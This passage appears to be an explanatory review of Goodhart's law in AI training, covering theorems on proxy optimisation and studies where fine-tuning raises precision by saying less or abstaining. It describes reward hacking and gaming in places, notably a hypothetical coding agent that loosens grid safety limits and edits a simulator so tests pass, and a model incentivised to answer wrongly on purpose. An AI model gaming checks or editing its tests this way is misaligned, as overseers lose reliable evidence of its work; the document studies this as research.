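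Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when this happens. Their result applies to plain selection, which keeps only outputs whose score is at least t, and it has three conditions:

- The target and the error are independent, and the target has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. At high levels, the sum of two independent errors exceeds the level about twice as often as a single error does, which means that one huge error usually accounts for a large sum.
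- The target's tail is lighter than the error's by a clear margin. For some p > 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The average target among selected outputs then returns to the average for all outputs. The developer ends up no worse off than without any selection, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normally distributed errors, and the independent target has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average target grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

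Between these two cases, the target can level off as selection gets harder. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this happens when the errors are exponential and the target is bounded. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and target become negatively correlated among the top scores.

A high overall correlation between proxy and target gives little protection when the proxy's errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can then be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 that share is about half, roughly what best-of-2 sampling keeps. At 0.99 it is 14%, or about best-of-7. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the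 correlation is 0.99, their formula suggests that the proxy stays informative until the developer keeps only about one output in 50 billion.

There is some evidence that reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were roughly normal, as were the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random sequences were harder to interpret. Light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also found that optimising against reward models behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws. But developers use many other graders, and a test suite that gives full marks to a program that exits early could easily have much larger errors.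 According to Kwa and colleagues, a KL penalty does not remove the danger from heavy tails.

### Errors that depend on the target

These theorems assume that target and error are independent, which they rarely are. A reward model probably makes its worst mistakes on strange outputs, which are mostly bad. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems not to hold in practice, and their own results also suggest this. Light-tailed, independent errors should never make the target fall, yet OpenAI researchers have measured such falls when optimising against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

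The objection weakens the reassuring theorem more than the alarming one, which shows that selection can fail even when errors are unrelated to quality. The reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily that assumption fails. The target is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. A grader scores outputs perfectly if their target value is below −1 or above 1, and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those in between. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

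The average target among selected outputs is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, 0.57 at 2 and 0.32 at 4, because mediocre outputs whose scores are raised by error displace the excellent ones. At higher thresholds it rises slowly towards 1 without exceeding it. (The limit should be 1, rather than the 0 given by Kwa and colleagues, because normally distributed errors still favour the best of the mediocre outputs.) If the grader made errors of that size on *every* output, the average at a threshold of 4 would be 0.98 and would keep rising. Removing the errors on the best and worst outputs therefore makes strong selection less effective.

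Optimising a proxy can make the target worse when the proxy's error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target, but its tail is thickest where the target is lowest. Selecting for high proxy scores then favours terrible outputs, and the expected target falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Which outputs get a grader's largest errors therefore matters more than the average size of its errors.

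### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead compare whole policies. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, which for a language model is the set of probabilities it gives to every output. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the target. In the hospital example, if F1 stands in for the target, precision is hackable because it ranks the fine-tuned model higher and F1 ranks it lower. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when the target ranks one higher, but it never reverses their order.

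Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is possible, an unhackable proxy either gives all policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the target does. The reason is that expected reward is linear, so a policy that mixes two behaviours earns the weighted average of their rewards. Suppose three behaviours have these values:

| Behaviour | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
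| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

The proxy's only error is that it doesn't distinguish B from C, but that is enough for a worse policy to score higher. A policy that does C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time scores 5.5 on the proxy, more than B, but only 1 on the target, much less than B. Language models sample their outputs, so they can mix behaviours like this. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to them too.

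Unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of distinct policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy can safely omit things only if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

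Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training might never reach. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking. In practice, this depends on which policies a training run passes through. The theorem still rules out finding a simplified reward that is safe no matter how a model optimises it.

### Where the target turns

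*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often raises the target before lowering it. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's measures how much the two rewards differ.

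Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle is under 90 degrees, the target rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, but moving that way may lower the target. Each further face forces another turn, after which the target may also fall. The hospital's model might follow a path like this. At first it can drop false items and find more real ones at the same time. Once it can't tell the remaining candidates apart, it can raise precision only by listing fewer items.

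This account gives a rule for when to stop training if the developer knows that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ. As the path turns away from the proxy's direction, each step raises the proxy by less. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the largest gain possible in any direction. Beyond that point, at least one target within θ of the proxy would start to fall. The threshold is half the maximum gain when θ is 30 degrees and about 17% of it when θ is 10 degrees.

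Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly drawn rewards. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops early enough to prevent a fall for every possible target within the angle, and most of those targets would have kept rising.

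A developer can't easily apply the rule to a language model. Each possible text so far is a separate situation, so there are far too many to track, and nobody knows θ in advance. If the developer's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A more modest practical lesson is that the target is at greater risk of falling when the proxy's gains become small relative to how much the model is changing.

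### Proxies for very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extreme case in which an agent is capable enough to find the best possible policy for a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent reaches them.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. An untrained agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, while a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward could change the world in ways that are good for nobody. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. In one example, a coding agent maintains software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It lowers the outage count by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it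 edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a serious blackout more likely, whereas an incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true goal that a safe proxy must contain. In a simplified version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × KL(v ‖ s)

Here s is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is the required chance of a safe result, and p is the chance that the agent can reach any given outcome. The KL term compares two biased coins and roughly reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

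The minimum depends heavily on the numbers. If 1% of outcomes are safe, the required chance is 50% and p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent, including all its future logs and inputs, might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

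The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the multiplier could stay as large. But their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all reachable or all out of reach. A broad cluster such as "the grid stays on" should be easier to reach than any one detailed history, which would make the multiplier smaller. The theorem therefore identifies a real danger, but it does not establish that practical reward models fall short of the minimum.

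A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than the harmless baseline, however little information the designer can provide. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimisation. Both theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward in advance, so they don't show how much it would help to keep correcting the reward during training.

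### Questions to ask of a proposed metric

1. Regressional: how much does the score change when a different annotator, or the same grader on a second run, scores the same output? If the variation is large compared with the differences between outputs, the developer should expect much smaller gains than the scores suggest.
2. Extremal: what would an output with an absurdly high score look like, and did anyone check the metric on outputs like that? For precision, it could be a list with a single obvious item. A developer can write a few such outputs by hand and judge them before training starts.
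3. Causal: if somebody raised the score directly, would the target rise too? Deleting every doubtful item raises precision without finding a single extra side effect.
4. Adversarial: what can the model change besides its answer, and who else benefits from a high score? Test files, logs and the text that a grader reads are all possible routes to a higher score.

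## Fine-tuning that raises precision by saying less

The hospital's model is hypothetical, but researchers have measured similar changes in real fine-tuning runs. A model can raise its precision by putting fewer facts into each answer or by answering fewer questions.

### Fewer facts in each answer

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers, such as biographies. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check each one against Google search results. If an answer makes T claims and the search results support F of them, its precision is F / T.

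In the first stage, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then trained it with either DPO or GRPO on about 4,000 other questions. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
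|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect as the hospital's training. Precision rose by 10.9 points, while the number of correct claims fell on all six benchmarks, by a quarter on average. The most precise of ten answers is often a short one, so choosing it favoured shorter answers even though nobody asked for them. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which may explain part of the drop in correct claims. The win rate stayed at about 50%, so a developer who tracked only precision and win rate would have missed the drop.

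Chen and colleagues expected DPO to shorten the answers too, so they trained only on pairs of answers that differed by more than 10 points in precision but by no more than 10% in length. The number of correct claims recovered to slightly above the original model's. However, GPT-4o now preferred the original model's answers most of the time, so controlling for length was not enough to keep the answers helpful.

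### Counting correct claims instead of recall

Recall is hard to define for open-ended answers. A hospital record contains a fixed number of side effects, but nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography. VeriScore's version of recall divides F, the number of correct claims, by a constant K, the median number of claims extracted per answer in the dataset. If K is 25, an answer with 40 correct claims has a recall of 1.6, above the usual maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore report F itself. They also reject length as a measure of detail, since false claims make an answer longer too.

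Counting correct claims has its own weakness, because the claims may have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The reply scored high on both F and precision.

The reward for GRPO tries to cover all of this:

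reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero. The added 1 also lowers the score of very short answers, so a single correct claim scores 0.5, while fifty correct claims score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 29 to 44 correct claims adds about 0.04 at λ = 0.1, as much as four points of precision, and a tenth of that at λ = 0.01. The third term rewards relevance and general quality. At μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much as ten points of precision.

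Chen and colleagues tried the terms in different combinations:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
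| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only reward produced answers that were no less detailed and had more correct claims than the original model's, despite the warning in the paper's introduction that optimising factuality alone produces much shorter answers. The 1 added to T can explain only a little of this increase, since it hardly matters at thirty claims. Relevance suffered, with the win rate falling to 43.5%.

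Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Precision and the number of correct claims can both rise while the answers get less useful, so the two together are not a reliable substitute for F1.

Compared with training on precision alone, adding the relevance term reversed the drop in win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points and produced one fewer correct claim per answer. Adding a small reward for detail as well gave 13% more correct claims and still kept the win rate above 50%. With ten times the weight on detail, the win rate fell below 50% again and the answers contained more unsupported claims.

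Chen and colleagues made all these measurements automatically, because having a person check a single long answer costs an estimated $4. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare answers during training and a different model, GPT-4o, to compare them in testing. But the relevance term rewards winning a comparison and the win rate measures the same kind of thing, so it isn't surprising that the term helped.

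Another study, however, found that online training on truthfulness can reduce detail. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on a reward model's estimate of how true its claims were, plus small terms for style, format and length. On LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724. Recall, which measures correct claims against a fixed quota of 32, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, and F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.422. On the two other benchmarks with a recall score, the same training raised recall slightly, but win rates were only 36.8% and 15.3%. Whether a precision reward reduces detail, relevance or both seems to depend on the questions.

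Li and colleagues found a way to estimate how many facts a model leaves out. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. They then rewarded the model for covering the checklist as well as for being truthful. With half the weight on truthfulness, LongWiki precision was 0.552, recall 0.681 and F1 0.568, all higher than before training. Because the checklist contains only facts the original model could already produce, recall here measures whether training made the model omit things it could say before. It doesn't measure whether the answers are complete.

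### Fewer questions answered

In *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), the trained model wrote longer responses but rarely reached an answer. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on legal questions with yes-or-no answers. The reward counted case citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 after scaling, and ignored whether the answer was right. They tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks. The counts and F1 scores below are calculated from the rates they report, with precision defined as accuracy among answered questions and recall as overall accuracy.

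| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 288 (90.0%) | 35 (10.9%) |
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Accuracy when answered (precision) | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Overall accuracy (recall) | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Even F0.5 falls from 0.54 to 0.25.

The main cause was probably the software's limit of 256 tokens per response. The prompt required the answer on the last line, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, so many would have reached the limit before the answer line.

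The model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer. Sahoo and Shenk point out that the reward did not encourage answering. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Testing the trained model with a higher length limit would show whether its answers were merely cut off, but the researchers left this for future work. A user with the same limit would see the same responses in either case.

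Thirty-five answers are too few to establish that precision really rose, though the measured increase from 55.6% to 65.7% is consistent with the familiar trade of recall for precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes both the original 55.6% and the 50% expected from guessing. A model that was still right 55.6% of the time would get at least 23 out of 35 answers right about 15% of the time.

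The 35 answers were also not a random sample of the questions. Eighteen came from two tasks, on consumer contracts and overruled precedents, and the original model had been right on 75% of the contract questions it answered. If the original model had answered the same mix of tasks, its accuracy would have been about 59%, so the choice of questions explains roughly three of the ten points. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% was one correct answer out of five. Sahoo and Shenk, who trained the model only once, treat the ten-point rise as weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, and the rise is no stronger as evidence that training made the model more precise.

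### A precision gain that cost almost no recall

Fine-tuning can raise precision with little loss of recall. In *CSRP*, GRPO raised a Chinese text corrector's precision from 48.73% to 57.17%, while recall fell from 35.80% to 35.60%. F1 rose from 41.3 to 43.9. On a separate spelling test, precision rose by 7.37 points and recall fell by 0.72.

Some of this came from extra data, because GRPO used 67,000 sentences that the earlier model had never seen. When the researchers used those sentences for supervised fine-tuning instead, precision reached 52.20% and recall 36.00%. Compared with that model, GRPO raised precision by 4.97 points and lowered recall by 0.40 points, which is still a good trade-off.

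The three training runs had similar gains in precision at very different costs:

| Training run | Precision | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% → 55.9% | 26% |
| Legal questions, GRPO | 55.6% → 65.7% (uncertain) | 86% |
| Chinese correction, GRPO | 48.7% → 57.2% | 0.6% |

One likely reason is how the Chinese reward treated doing nothing. It measures how many single-character edits separate the source sentence, the model's version and the correct version. Take a sentence with two wrong characters:

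| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fixes both | 10 |
| Fixes one and changes nothing else | 4.5 |
| Fixes both but makes one needless change | 2.8 |
| Changes nothing | −3 |

Leaving a correct sentence alone scores 2, and changing it scores −2. Ignoring an error scores as badly as a failed correction, so caution is rewarded only when there is nothing to correct.

This reward also favours attempting a correction when the model is unsure. Suppose a sentence has a 50% chance of containing an error. Leaving it alone earns −0.5 on average. Attempting a correction earns 6.5c − 2.5 on average, where c is the chance that it completely fixes the error if there is one. The attempt is worthwhile if c is above 31%, whereas a precision reward would require a much higher chance. GRPO weakens this effect by dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks the large rewards on faulty sentences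 more than the small ones on correct sentences.

The starting model also mattered. It corrected too much, making about 358 correct edits and 377 wrong ones per 1,000 real errors. After GRPO, it made 356 correct edits and 267 wrong ones, so training removed about 110 wrong edits but only about two correct ones. This requires a model that can at least roughly distinguish its wrong edits from its correct ones. The legal model started out close to chance, so it probably had little ability to identify which answers to withhold, and its reward did not encourage it to learn.

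The experiments don't show how much the reward and the starting model each contributed. The main comparisons vary the training stages but keep the same reward. GRPO had almost the same effect on a weaker starting model that lacked the extra pretraining, but that model also corrected too much. Its precision rose by 8.41 points and its recall fell by 0.27.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Scoring by accuracy alone encourages a model to guess instead of saying less. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making confident false statements after training. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if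 it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score such a response below a passable answer with false details. A developer who chooses checkpoints by benchmark scores therefore selects for guessing, even if the training reward is neutral.

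Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To ask for answers only above a confidence of t, the scorer deducts t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

where p is the chance of being right, and this is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip, since that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Kalai and colleagues want this added to the main benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would carry little weight if every other test rewarded guessing.

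### Putting a price on abstention

Several groups have since built such a penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward r for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above (1 + r) / 2. The table shows the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents provided. Precision and F1 are calculated from the reported rates, again with overall accuracy as recall.

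| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 52.9% | 0.51 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68.2% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74.5% | 0.64 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76.2% | 0.61 |

With an abstention reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model almost completely stopped abstaining. Raising the reward to 0 halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Raising it again to +0.5 increased precision by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by another 6.1 points. A developer who chose the setting by precision would pick +0.5, although F1 is higher at 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that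 the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and recommends a moderate reward.

The same reward can reduce accuracy much more in a weaker model. On CRAG without retrieved documents, training with an abstention reward of 0 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's precision from 39% to 74%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 79% to 34%, and its overall accuracy fell from 30.6% to 24.9%. Some of this decline is expected, because the reward favours answering only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and a weaker model has fewer such questions. A model that withheld only its worse-than-even guesses could not have lost many correct answers on questions it knew well, but these totals don't show which questions the model stopped answering.

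*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reward itself makes models abstain too much. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the +1, 0, −1 reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, but it also cut correct ones from 38.7% to 34.9%. With a plain accuracy reward, 56.3% of answers were correct and the rest were wrong.

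They traced the caution to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. Abstentions score highest in these groups, so the update makes abstaining more likely, even if the model could have found the right answer with more attempts. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the model stops learning from that question.

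Gao and colleagues therefore make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of sampled answers. Abstaining earns −1 if any answer in the group is correct and +1 if none is. They also start training with a mixture of this reward and the plain accuracy reward, so that the model first learns to answer what it can. On Natural Questions, this gave 42.7% correct answers, 16.7% wrong answers and 40.6% abstentions. The model gave clearly more correct answers than with the fixed reward, but also somewhat more wrong ones. The plain accuracy reward still scores highest on F1, at 0.56 against 0.54, because F1 doesn't treat a wrong answer as much worse than a missing one.

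Two other methods set the abstention reward from an estimate of the chance p that the model will get the question right. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at 1 − 2p, with +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that search for information, starts from 1 − p, with 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and then adjusts it if the model is refusing too much or too little. Before that adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above 50% under both formulas, the same threshold as with the fixed +1, 0, −1 reward, but the incentive on either side of it doubles. A developer who needs a threshold of 90% would still have to raise the penalty for mistakes.

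An even more generous reward for abstaining can work if training doesn't go too far. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get full marks by never answering. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, keeping correct answers and replacing doubtful ones is the smallest change that earns the reward. If so, the model still answers questions because training kept it close to the original model, and much heavier optimisation might lead it to abstain even when it knows the answer.

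### When a penalty silences the model

Even a well-chosen penalty can make a model stop answering questions it would get right, because of how the model learns. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty large enough that answering everything would lose points. An ideal model would keep answering the easy questions. But on 500 easy test questions, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

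Penalties on the hard questions had made the model less willing to answer any question. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.

A KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but here it fails when it is most needed, once the model has almost stopped answering. If a is the probability of answering, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by a × (1 − a). This factor falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so both gradients shrink as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, the score for abstaining, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

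The smaller model had not recovered by step 8,000, but a larger, 7-billion-parameter version did. It also stopped answering by step 10 and gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps, then began answering again somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and the eighth gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. If the eighth answer is correct instead, its advantage is +2.65. Once the model answers so rarely that most groups contain at most one answer, training reinforces answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set the penalty at 9 so that the model would answer only above 90%. The model could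 then abstain too often on questions it knows and also answer too often on questions it doesn't.

These results don't contradict *TruthRL*. Its penalty was 1 point, so the threshold was 50% anyway, and Che and colleagues suggest that answering all of its training questions probably wouldn't have lost points. They built their own mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They tested only short factual questions, and the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, so the results might differ for refusals written in ordinary prose.

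Their solution is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, leaving the developer to decide at deployment which answers to withhold. The reported confidence earns 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This term alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 40% chance of being right that reports 40% earns 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Adding 2 points for a correct answer removes this incentive, since the honest attempt then earns 1.56 on average.

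With this reward, the smaller model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model was confident enough to answer 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. The researchers measured confidence with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. They have not tested whether the confidence a model states in words would work as well.

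## Better single answers and a narrower range of answers

Training can improve each answer a model gives while reducing the variety of answers it can give. A score based on one answer per prompt then rises without reflecting the loss. By contrast, when a model lists fewer items or declines more questions, the gaps are visible in its output.

### Precision and recall for whole distributions

Stories and other open-ended texts have no fixed list of correct items to count, so researchers have borrowed a version of precision and recall from image generation. It compares the distribution of texts people write for a task with the distribution of texts the model writes. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the range of people's texts, and recall is the share of people's texts that fall within the range of the model's.

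Suppose a reference collection is half world news and half sport. A model that writes only world news, but covers it fully, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A model that writes equally about world news, sport, business and science has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, estimated precision and recall from 4,000 human texts and 4,000 model texts. They used GPT-2 to turn each text into a point, with similar texts close together, and drew a ball around each human text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of model texts that land in any ball. Recall is the share of human texts that land in balls drawn the same way around the model texts. Larger balls push both numbers towards 1, and outlying texts can distort them,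 so the numbers are better for comparing models than for judging one alone.

The study compared base models such as Llama 2 and Mistral with versions tuned to follow instructions, some of them also trained on human preferences. When continuing web pages, the tuned versions had higher precision and lower recall. When writing biographies, they recovered much of their variety if the prompt contained more examples, so they could still produce some of the missing range but did not do so by default.

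Those models are now old, but *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in five newer open models that wrote stories from 53 prompts. The developers of two of them, OLMo and OLMo 2, publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. DPO reduced variety the most, supervised fine-tuning reduced it somewhat less, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers had little further effect. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because it came after DPO had already narrowed the range and it does not train story writing.

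### Pass@k

For problems with checkable answers, a simpler measure of range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Compare two models:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A solves every problem 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
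| Model B solves half the problems 80% of the time and the rest never | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Model B is better for somebody who asks once, but A is already ahead with two attempts.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With 3 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Putting p = 0.3 into the first formula would give 0.83. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator has no such bias.

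### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but narrows the range of problems they can solve given many attempts. They compared base and trained versions of open models on maths, code and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

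On this view, training adds no new correct answers and only makes the model more likely to give those the base model could already find. In support, Yue and colleagues also found that the problems a trained model solved on AIME 2024, a maths contest, were nearly a subset of those its base model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved in an easier benchmark, and for 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k, so the small models were capable of learning more.

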